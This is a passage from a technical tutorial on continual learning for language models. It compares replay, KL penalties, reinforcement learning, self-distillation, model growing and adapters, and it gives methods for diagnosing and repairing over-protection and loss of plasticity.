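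Replay can also hinder new learning in a model with little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English for different lengths of time and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a target loss. With a weak KL penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the smallest and longest-trained models had not reached the target after 100 passes through the data. No weights were locked, but training did not produce weights that worked well enough for both languages. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

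Replay can make training faster if the model has enough capacity. A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps. Marek and colleagues used replay to train at a high rate without the forgetting it would otherwise have caused. Their replay batches were usually a quarter the size of the new-task batches, so each step processed 25% more examples. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights and a single new task.

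### Staying close in behaviour

The KL penalty on replayed text is a form of distillation, with the old model as the reference. It can let the weights change more than a penalty on the weights themselves would, because very different weights can produce the same output. For example, if a unit computes $a\max(0,bx)$ with $a=b=1$, changing $a$ to 0.1 and $b$ to 10 leaves every output the same, but a penalty on weight changes would penalize both changes. Conversely, a small change to a weight with a very active input can ruin an answer.

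Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) compared how well several measures of change predict forgetting. They pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones and tested it on the clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many behaviours solved the task. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained.

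| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the old model, on new-task inputs | 0.96 |
| The same with the two models swapped (reverse KL) | 0.93 |
| Weight change, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Total absolute weight change | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |

For language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71. A trainer can measure it without any old data, but it is unclear why a change of behaviour on new inputs should predict losses on old ones. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments.

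### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from answers that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning the model learns from answers it has just produced, which tends to keep it near its old behaviour. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only the correct samples gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, which is a reverse KL divergence of $\log 2\approx0.69$ from the old model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other fully correct behaviour has a smaller divergence. If a demonstrator always writes B, supervised training pulls the model towards always answering B, which has a divergence of $\log 10\approx2.3$.

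By the same calculation, reinforcement learning will struggle to teach a model an unfamiliar fact. If the model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, almost none of its attempts will be rewarded, so learning the fact could take an impractical number of samples.

Chen and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on following instructions, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. The supervised models learned from correct answers generated by a 70-billion-weight model. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, scores several of the model's own answers to each question against one another. In the table, "lost elsewhere" is the average drop in points on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety. A negative number is an improvement.

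| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Lost elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

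Reinforcement learning forgot far less in every row, but it gained about 7 points less than supervised training on following instructions with both models.

GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, and removing it made little difference except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO in most cases, so Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is what limits forgetting. But in some of those cases, models trained with REINFORCE also learned much less. Llama gained 7.5 points on the arithmetic puzzle with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO, and may have forgotten little because it changed little.

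Fully on-policy training requires new samples at every step. Chen and colleagues trained a model with supervision on its own correct answers, generating a new set only at the start of each pass through the data. They found that this improved performance at least about as much as training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. It takes much less compute than fully on-policy training and is an option for any task where answers can be checked automatically.

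### Self-distillation

Many open-ended tasks come with good examples but no automatic score. For such tasks, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a model as its own teacher. The teacher's prompt contains the question and an expert's answer. The student is the same model prompted without the expert's answer. It generates a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, because a frozen teacher limited learning and an exact copy of the student made training unstable.

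The method works only if an expert's demonstration makes the model a better teacher. On a task that requires choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with a demonstration. The teacher was also closer to the original model than a supervised model was (a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26).

The table shows accuracy on each new task before the slash and the average over six older tests, including programming, after it. That average was 65.5% before training. After supervised training, the repair stage adds on-policy distillation from the original model.

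| New task | Before | Supervised | Supervised, then repair | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 66.0 / 60.2 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 35.6 / 62.6 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation led to more learning and less forgetting than supervised training on all three tasks. It still caused some losses that the averages don't show. After training on chemistry, the instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, compared with 35.3% after supervised training. When one model learned all three tasks in turn, it kept each skill with self-distillation but lost earlier ones with supervised training.

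Self-distillation can also teach new facts, because the teacher can read them in its prompt. The same researchers tested this with articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of questions completely correctly, compared with 80% after supervised training on questions and answers. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%, respectively. The teacher needed a worked answer as well as the article. With the article alone, the 89% score fell to 75%.

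The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also worked better with larger models, because smaller ones learn less from examples in a prompt. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, 4 points higher with 7 billion weights and 7 points higher with 14 billion. It worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. This needs a large change in behaviour, and a method that stays close to the old behaviour may preserve too much of it.

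Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theoretical explanation for why self-distillation causes little forgetting. They model reasoning as a path through a graph, with easy steps inside clusters and hard steps between them. The teacher gets hints only about the hard steps, so self-distillation changes only the weights for choices at those points. Supervised training changes the weights for every step on the path and can overwrite old ones. They assume that the pretrained model already handles the easy steps well and gives every hard step some small probability. Their argument also implies that self-distillation preserves some of the old model's mistakes.

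### The learning rate as a rival explanation

The choice of learning rate may explain some of the apparent advantage of on-policy training. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) objects that many comparisons tune each method only for performance on the new task, as the self-distillation study did. A high learning rate chosen because it adds a point on the new task can then make supervised training look much more prone to forgetting than it needs to be.

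*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested this by distilling on either the student's own samples or outside samples. The best average accuracies on the new tasks were 72% and 73%. With one form of the KL loss, lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting while accuracy stayed similar. At equal learning rates, the model trained on outside samples forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison.

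One result in *Retaining by Doing* also fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues trained models on correct answers sampled once from the original model. The argument in *RL's Razor* implies that these targets are the closest to the old behaviour, yet the models forgot a great deal. Cutting the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduced the forgetting, but it also reduced new learning, even with five times as many passes through the data. The learning rate was therefore only part of the explanation in that experiment. *RL's Razor* compared the best trade-offs from dozens of settings for each method, and reinforcement learning still did better.

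The source of the training answers may matter more than whether the model samples them during training. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a network forgot less after supervised training on the correct labelling closest to its old behaviour than after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between new learning and forgetting. A trainer with a fixed set of demonstrations should therefore try lower learning rates, and perhaps have the model rewrite the demonstrations in its own words, before trying on-policy training.

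### Growing the model

A trainer can also lock the old model and add new weights for the new task. If these start at random values, they disturb the old behaviour, and if they start at zero, they reuse nothing the model knows. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, avoid both problems by copying the feed-forward layers. Such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$, applies a simple function $\sigma$ and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_2$. Splitting its output into two equal halves changes nothing:

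$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x) = \tfrac12W_2\,\sigma(W_1x) + \tfrac12W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

In the stricter variant, G-Freeze, the trainer locks the first half and trains the second. The new weights start with everything the old layer had learned, and the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins. Growing every layer increases the number of weights by about 60%. Growing only the nine or ten layers whose weights changed most in a trial run worked equally well and added about 30%.

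With Gemma 3 1B, G-Freeze matched or beat full fine-tuning on English-to-French translation, judging whether one sentence implies another, and science questions. The translation result suggests that a model with enough new weights can learn an open-ended task while its old weights stay locked. Accuracy on pronoun resolution, the only test of old abilities, stayed within about 2 points as the number of grown layers varied.

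With full fine-tuning, the score on that test fell almost to zero after two of the tasks, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of growing the model. The test has two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score near zero probably reflects a change of answer format, as in the LoRA run on TRACE. The learning rate was also 0.001, 20 to 200 times the rates in the self-distillation study.

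Adila and colleagues report that G-Freeze scored below their other variant, G-Train, on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, but they show the scores only in a plot. G-Train unlocks both the original $W_1$ and its copy, and locks both copies of $W_2$, where earlier research suggests that models store facts. G-Train forgot slightly more as the number of grown layers increased. Locking the whole original model was therefore slightly over-protective for this task.

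G-Train probably gains nothing from the added weights. Its two copies of $W_1$ start out identical and feed identical locked weights, so they receive identical gradients. Unless something such as random noise makes them differ, they stay identical, and the grown model can do only what the original could do with $W_1$ trained and $W_2$ locked. Training the original model that way would be an easy way to check this. G-Freeze does not have this problem, because it trains only one copy.

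As with LoRA, locking the original weights does not guarantee retention, because the trained half still affects the output for old inputs. Removing that half and doubling the locked half's contribution would restore the old model. Adila and colleagues taught each model one new task. If eight tasks each added another full set of copies, the model would grow to 5.8 times its original size, and every answer would take correspondingly more computation.

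### Separate adapters

Another method adds fewer weights by training a separate LoRA adapter for each task and loading only the one that the current input needs. Each adapter stays fixed after training, so learning a new task cannot reduce performance on earlier ones. For Llama 2 7B, a rank-8 adapter on every attention and feed-forward matrix has about 20 million weights, or 0.3% of the model. Eight adapters would add 2.4%.

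The system must then use the right adapter for each input. This is easy if users press a "summarise" button, but otherwise the system needs a router, a classifier that assigns each input to a task. If the right adapter scores 80, a wrong one scores 30 and the router is right 90% of the time, the average score is 75. Routing errors therefore lower the average by 5 points even though no adapter has forgotten anything. Requests that combine tasks, such as summarising a program, may not suit any single adapter.

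Separate adapters also prevent tasks from sharing what they learn. Training on code cannot improve the summarising adapter, and an adapter trained from scratch gains nothing from earlier tasks. Starting each adapter from a copy of an earlier one would restore some forward transfer, but not backward transfer. An adapter's rank can also be too low for a task with a lot of new material, so its intransigence still needs to be measured.

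### Requirements and costs

| Approach | What it needs | What it protects | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored examples | Old examples and permission to keep them | Rehearsed tasks and, with varied examples, some others | Storage; more training time or fewer new examples |
| Self-generated replay | A copy of the old model and a way to prompt it | Much the same, including the old model's errors | Generating the text |
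| KL penalty on old or similar text | The old model and suitable text | Its predictions on that text | Running a second model; slow learning if capacity is short |
| Reinforcement learning | An automatic score and some early successes | Most behaviour the new task does not need to change | Repeated sampling; poor at teaching unknown facts |
| Self-distillation | Demonstrations and a model that learns well from prompts | General abilities and earlier skills | About 2.5 times the computation; weak for large changes of behaviour |
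| Growing the model | Room for up to 60% more weights | Most old behaviour; the old model is recoverable | Memory and slower answers |
| Separate adapters | A task label or a router | Earlier tasks exactly, if routing is right | Routing errors and no sharing between tasks |

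## Finding out why a model will not learn, and repairing it

Suppose a trainer has used one of these methods for several tasks, and the model now scores 55 on a new task where the trainer expected 80. The protection may be too strong, but other faults can produce the same score. Long training may have reduced the model's ability to learn. The learning rate may be badly chosen, or the run too short. The training data may contain errors or differ too much from the test. The scorer may be marking good answers as wrong. Weakening the protection helps only with the first fault and makes the model more likely to forget the old tasks, so the trainer should find the cause before changing anything.

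### Checks that take minutes

The simplest check is to run the reference answers through the scorer as if the model had written them. They should score close to 100. The trainer should then read the model's answers that the scorer marked wrong. If it marked 45 out of 100 wrong and 18 of those are in fact right, the model's real score is 73 rather than 55.

If the training loss was still falling steadily at the end, the run was too short, and the trainer should continue it before suspecting anything else. The trainer can also unlock every weight in a copy of the model and train it on only 50 examples. A model with billions of weights can memorise 50 examples, so if the loss stays high, the problem is probably the learning rate or the training code. Reading those 50 examples may also reveal wrong or badly formatted answers.

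### Two training runs that separate the causes

If the quick checks find nothing, the trainer needs two more runs on the new task's data. The first starts from the weights saved just before the new task, removes all protection and trains every weight. The second does the same but starts from the original pretrained model, which has learned none of the earlier tasks. Each run needs its own search over learning rates. If full training needs too much memory, high-rank LoRA on every layer is a reasonable substitute.

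Let $P$ be the protected model's score, $R_{\text{unlocked}}$ the score of the unlocked copy and $R_{\text{original}}$ that of the original model. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{original}}-P = (R_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{unlocked}}) + (R_{\text{unlocked}}-P)$$

The second bracket is intransigence, measured against an unprotected copy with the same history. The first bracket is the effect of that history. These are some possible results for a protected model that scores 55:

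| Unlocked copy | Original model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 80 | Over-protection |
| 57 | 80 | Loss of plasticity, or damage from earlier tasks |
| 56 | 54 | Data, settings or scoring |
| 68 | 80 | Over-protection (13 points) and the model's history (12 points) |
| 79 | 62 | Over-protection, in a model whose earlier tasks help with the new one |

If the scores are 79 and 80, the data and the scorer must be sound, and the model can still learn once the locks are removed. If they are 57 and 80, removing the locks barely helps, so weakening the protection would risk performance on the old tasks for almost no gain. If all three scores are near 55, neither the locks nor the training history explains the result, and the expected score of 80 may have been unrealistic.

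Small differences in score between runs can be due to chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could be chance.

A result like 57 and 80 could mean that the model has lost plasticity, or that the earlier tasks erased a skill the new task needs. A model that has forgotten how to program will be slow to learn a new programming language, even if it can learn other things as well as before. To tell the two causes apart, the trainer can take the copies saved after each earlier task and train them all on the same task, one unrelated to any in the sequence. If later copies learn it more slowly than earlier ones, plasticity is declining. If they all learn it well, the model has more likely lost a skill the new task needs.

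### Comparing losses and locating the harmful locks

Comparing the training loss with the test score helps to interpret these runs. If the protected model finishes with a training loss of 1.1 and the unlocked copy with 0.4, the protected model couldn't fit the data. If both reach 0.4 but score 55 on the test, they have learned the training examples, but what they learned doesn't carry over to the test.

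The loss on the correct test answers then helps narrow down the cause. A high loss suggests that there are too few training examples or that they are unlike the test. A low loss means the model gives the correct answers high probability but still fails to produce answers the scorer accepts. It may be answering in the wrong format, or making mistakes at the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right.

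Once the unlocked copy has shown that protection is the cause, the new task's gradient can help locate the harmful locks. The trainer runs a few hundred new examples through the model saved before the task, averages their gradients $g$ and computes

$$\text{locked share of the gradient} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{locked}} g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

Here the trainer averages the gradients across examples before squaring, unlike in the Fisher score, because the aim is to find which weights the task as a whole would change. A mask that locked a random 70% of the weights would hold about 70% of the squared gradient. If the real mask locks 70% of the weights but holds 96% of the squared gradient, it covers most of the weights that training on the new task would change.

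Breaking the sum down by layer and type of matrix shows which weights to unlock first. Even a small group of weights can matter, as the embeddings and output layer did in half fine-tuning.

This measure can't replace the unlocking run, because unlocked weights can sometimes make up for locked ones. The trainer should unlock the suspected group, train again and see whether the score approaches 79.

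### Loss of plasticity in language models

A model can lose plasticity even when none of its weights are locked. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested for this with the Vietnamese test described earlier, using models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights excluding embeddings. The models trained on each language for 5 billion tokens before moving to the next, for up to 48 cycles of eight languages. The researchers reset the optimiser at the start of every task, so stale optimiser values could not explain slower learning.

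Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. Training on the other languages helped at first, especially in the larger models, and the 314-million-weight model's result improved by more than 1.5% before it began to worsen. The two smallest models got worse straight after the first cycle, while the 83-million-weight model did so only after the seventh. From the low point of each model's curve, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted

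$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks before learning begins to slow and $P$ is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, and a model ten times larger lasts 6.7 times as long. The number of training tokens per weight that a model can take before the onset falls as it grows.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity without abrupt changes of task, when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages. The 27-million-weight model took longer to lose plasticity on the mixture, falling below its first Vietnamese result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages one at a time.

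No measurement inside the models reliably signalled loss of plasticity. In the 53-million-weight model, over 95% of the units in one layer became *dormant*, meaning their average activity was at most 1% of the layer's average. But in the 12-million-weight model, dormancy stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning continued to get worse. Average weight size and the behaviour of attention heads were no more reliable. A trainer who suspects loss of plasticity therefore has to measure learning directly, on a task outside the sequence.

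### Models with too much pretraining

The original model in the diagnostic test may itself have lost some ability to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining, choosing the learning rate that worked best on the new task. Before fine-tuning, later copies performed steadily better. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on that task than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on other tests, roughly level with a copy that had seen half as much text.

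Part of this is forgetting. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models made those with more pretraining lose more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. When OLMo-1B learned to answer questions about images, extra pretraining never hurt performance on the new task, but it did increase the drop in performance on other tasks.

Such sensitivity can lead trainers to over-protect a model. If an ordinary update damages old skills more, the trainer has a reason to lower the learning rate or strengthen the protection, and either can leave the new task half learned. Springer and colleagues found that limiting how far the weights moved reduced the damage but could also limit adaptation.

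### Weight decay in pretraining

The settings used in pretraining also affect later learning. One of these is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, in proportion to its size. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medicine and common sense.

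Stronger weight decay than usual gave better results after fine-tuning. Of the strengths tested, 1.0 was best on reasoning tasks for models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, and 0.3 was best for a one-billion-weight model pretrained on 140 tokens per weight. That model had its lowest pretraining loss at the usual strength of 0.1 (2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0). Choosing by pretraining loss would therefore have selected the version that did noticeably worse than the other two after fine-tuning.

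Han and colleagues measured plasticity as the score after fine-tuning, so a high score might come from better starting features rather than a greater ability to change. Their results give this explanation some support. Simple classifiers separated topics and sentiments more accurately when they used features from models trained with stronger weight decay, and that accuracy correlated with the scores after fine-tuning.

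Too much weight decay can instead stop weights from learning. In *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning* (2021), Zilly, Achille and colleagues described weights in image classifiers that had stopped changing although nobody had locked them. Suppose part of a network computes $abc\,x$ from an input $x$ and three weights. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $bc$, so if all three weights are zero, none of them receives any gradient. If they start close to zero, weight decay pulls them back to it. For example, if each weight is 0.01, the product $bc$ is only 0.0001, while a decay of 0.1 pulls $a$ toward zero with a strength of 0.001.

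These frozen weights appeared only at higher decay strengths. Resetting them improved learning on several new image tasks, provided the new dataset was large enough. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, and Adam-type optimisers enlarge small gradients, so freezing may affect language models less. Still, a decay strength of 10 badly damaged pretraining in the language-model experiments, so stronger decay helps only up to a point.

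### What carries over to larger models

Extrapolating the formula of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues puts the onset at 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion weights, and at about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Both estimates fit the findings of Springer and colleagues, who saw harm in OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens and none in a 7-billion-weight model at up to 3 trillion. But the 7-billion-weight model is over 20 times larger than any used to derive the formula, and many other formulas would also fit the absence of harm at 3 trillion tokens.

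Developers already train some models past the point where the formula predicts learning will start to slow. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the formula puts that point at about 10 trillion for a model of its size, yet people fine-tune it successfully. The formula doesn't predict how much learning will slow, and the changes in the small models were mostly gradual. Han and colleagues also caution that for very large or heavily trained models, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than the extra plasticity from weight decay.

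Fine-tuning sequences are tiny by comparison. Eight tasks of 5,000 examples, at 1,000 tokens each, come to 40 million tokens per pass. If a model with 7 billion weights scores 80 before such a sequence and 57 after, lost skills or too high a learning rate on an earlier task are more likely explanations than gradual loss of plasticity. For large models, it makes sense to suspect protection and settings first.

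### Releasing outdated locks

When the tests point to over-protection, the trainer can lock fewer weights, as in the sweep described earlier, or change which ones stay locked. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, do the second with evolving parameter isolation (EPI). At each step $t$, EPI updates a running score for every weight from its gradient $g_t$:

$$S_t = 0.99\,S_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t^2$$

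Every 500 steps, it rescales the scores within each layer to between 0 and 1, locks the 1% of weights with the highest scores and releases the rest. The number of locked weights therefore stays constant over the sequence.

Lin and colleagues compared EPI with fixed masks, chosen as in core parameter isolation. They trained Llama 3 8B in stages on mathematics, code, logic, instructions and conversation. Because conversation came late in the sequence, its score mostly reflects new learning. The table gives GPT-4's ratings of the conversations, out of 10. Staged training without protection scored 8.0 or 8.2, depending on how the tasks were grouped.

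| Share of weights locked | Fixed mask | EPI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| 2% | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 5% | 7.6 | 8.2 |

With a fixed mask, locking only 2% of the weights lowered the rating below that of unprotected training. Other methods locked far more weights without harm, but these masks locked the ones that had changed most in trial runs, and later tasks may have needed many of the same weights. The score on mathematics, the first task, also fell from 59.2% to 56.9% as the share of locked weights rose from 1% to 5%. Stronger protection should have helped the model retain mathematics, so the mask probably limited how well the model learned it in the first place.

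At the usual 1%, EPI beat the fixed mask on all five tasks with each of four models. Llama's mathematics score rose from 59.2% to 61.8% and its code score from 29.4 to 31.2. Lin and colleagues also report that Llama lost 6.1% of its mathematics score to forgetting with the fixed mask and 5.3% with EPI. If those figures describe the same runs, the scores just after learning were about 63.0% and 65.3%, so most of EPI's advantage in mathematics came from better learning.

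The moving mask explains only part of EPI's improvement over the fixed mask. Averaged over all tasks, the fixed mask scored 7.68 out of 10 and EPI scored 7.98. Rescaling the scores within each layer alone raised the fixed mask to 7.82, almost half of the difference.

By the end of training, EPI had replaced about 38% of the weights in its first mask, not over half as Lin and colleagues say. The overlap between the first and final masks did fall to 44.7%, by the same measure that core parameter isolation uses to group tasks, but two masks of equal size with that overlap share 62% of their weights. Many of the original locks were still useful by EPI's own measure.

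EPI is meant to protect old tasks, but it scores weights using gradients from the current data. The influence of any one gradient halves every 69 steps, so 500 steps into a new task, less than 1% of the old score remains. EPI then locks the weights with the largest gradients on the new task, which are the same ones that Fisher-guided masking would train. Still, when Lin and colleagues added noise to a sample of weights, the resulting changes in loss on an old task correlated with EPI's scores at 0.72 to 0.75 throughout training. The same weights apparently matter to both old and new tasks, which may be why locking more than a few of them does harm.

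A trainer who still has some old data could use it to choose which locked weights to release. The best candidates have a large gradient on the new task and a low importance score on the old ones. Storing EPI's scores takes as much memory as one of Adam's running averages, or 32 gigabytes for 8 billion weights at four bytes each.

### Keeping each task's footprint small

*Harmonizing the Past, Present, and Future* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced PaRSP, which aims to prevent over-protection late in a sequence of tasks by changing little of the model for each task. PaRSP uses a sample of 256 examples to find the neurons whose output most raises the probability of the correct answers. It trains only those neurons, 5% to 17% of the total, and locks the rest until the next task, when it selects neurons again. Within the selected neurons, it also projects gradients away from the main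 directions of old tasks' inputs, as gradient projection memory does.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The number before each arrow is the average score just after the model learned each task, and the number after it is the final average.

| Method | 4 classification tasks | 15 mostly classification tasks | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no protection | 80.8 → 79.6 | 83.8 → 74.8 | 82.4 → 65.1 |
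| LoRA, 2% replay | 80.9 → 80.3 | 85.0 → 82.0 | 85.7 → 78.7 |
| PaRSP | 86.0 → 86.3 | 88.2 → 88.0 | 80.1 → 73.8 |

PaRSP learned more than LoRA on the first two sequences and forgot almost nothing. On TRACE, the only one of the three that includes writing code, it learned 2.3 points less than unprotected LoRA and 5.6 points less than LoRA with replay, and finished 4.9 points behind LoRA with replay. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PaRSP's restrictions, because PaRSP trains some of the original weights while LoRA adds new ones. An unprotected run that trained all the original weights would have shown how much the restrictions reduced learning.

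Choosing which neurons to train had only a small effect on learning. On one order of the four classification tasks, training the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered the average just after learning from 86.2 to 85.2. Removing the projection hardly affected learning but lowered the final average from 87.0 to 83.6. Training only a small set of neurons therefore left the model well able to learn, and most of the retention came from the projection.

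It is harder to judge whether PaRSP keeps room for later tasks. At 17% per task, six tasks that shared no neurons would use up all of them. Chen and colleagues warn that the free input directions could run out in a very long sequence, and the longest they tested had 15 tasks. Their memory-saving version avoids running out by storing only about 128 of the 4,096 directions per layer in a model of this size. But under a fixed limit, new directions must eventually replace old ones, and the old tasks then lose their protection.

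PaRSP also requires the boundaries between tasks to be known. For a model that already scores 55, it is mainly a way to rerun the sequence or handle later tasks, whereas EPI could start releasing locks in the middle of a run.

### Partial reinitialisation

Releasing locks does nothing for a model that scores 57 with every weight free. Such a model may need its weights moved back towards a state from which it can learn, without erasing what they hold. FIRE, the method of Han and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied weight decay), does this once, between the old data and the new. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with the closest matrix whose columns have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another:

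$$\widetilde W = W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

Orthogonalizing a weight matrix $W$ keeps its singular directions and sets all its singular values to 1. A matrix with singular values of 3 and 0.1 passes signals along one direction 30 times as strongly as along the other, and it scales the gradients that flow back through it just as unevenly. After the change, it passes signals equally strongly along both directions. Han and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, orthogonalized weights limit how sharply the loss curves and how many units can be dormant.

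To save computation, FIRE only approximates this matrix. It divides $W$ by its overall size and then applies the update $X \leftarrow 1.5X-0.5XX^\top X$ five times. In the example, the updates raise the smaller singular value from about 0.033 to about 0.25 while the larger stays at about 1, so some of the old imbalance remains. The procedure adds less than 1% to training time.

Han and colleagues tested FIRE on a language model with 0.1 billion weights. They pretrained it on encyclopedia articles, then trained it further on a mixture of those articles and a much larger set of web pages. Without FIRE, the model did worse in the second stage the longer the first stage ran past its best point. With FIRE, it did well even after the longest first stage, and better than with shrink and perturb, a method that scales the weights down and adds noise.

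A full reset, which returns every weight to a random starting value, did worse than leaving the model alone. It restored the ability to learn but erased everything the model had learned about language, and the second stage could not make up for the loss. The gap narrowed as the first stage grew longer and the untreated model deteriorated. In image classification, where the network could relearn its features from the accumulated data, a full reset caused a sharp drop followed by a recovery. Resetting a pretrained language model erases far more, and no fine-tuning dataset could replace what is lost.

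FIRE has not been shown to preserve performance on old tasks without their data. In every supervised experiment, the second stage included the earlier examples, so the model could relearn whatever FIRE had damaged. Han and colleagues name this as their main limitation, along with the small size of the language model. The first stage also ran long enough for the model to overfit a small collection of text. The resulting loss of plasticity may differ from the gradual loss in models that never see the same text twice. For a company that has deleted its meeting transcripts, using FIRE would therefore be experimental, and it would be safer to try it on a copy of the model.

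### Testing the old tasks again

Every repair gives the model more freedom to change, so the trainer has to score all the old tasks again and compare each score with the one from just after the model learned that task. Suppose unlocking a group of weights raises the new task's score from 55 to 76 but lowers the summarising score from 78 to 66, when the trainer had allowed a drop of three points. The model was over-protected before the repair, and now it forgets too much. Unlocking a smaller group might bring the new task to 70 and keep summarising at 76, and adding some replay might then raise the new task's score further.

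After partial reinitialisation, the trainer should test the model before any further training and again at the end. The first test shows how much damage reinitialisation alone caused, and the second shows how much of it training repaired. If scores on old tasks collapse at the first test and there is no old data to restore them, the trainer should go back to the saved weights.

For some models, no repair will work. If the original model reached 80 in the diagnostic run, the trainer can keep that result by training a separate adapter for the new task on the original weights and using the model that can no longer learn for the old tasks.
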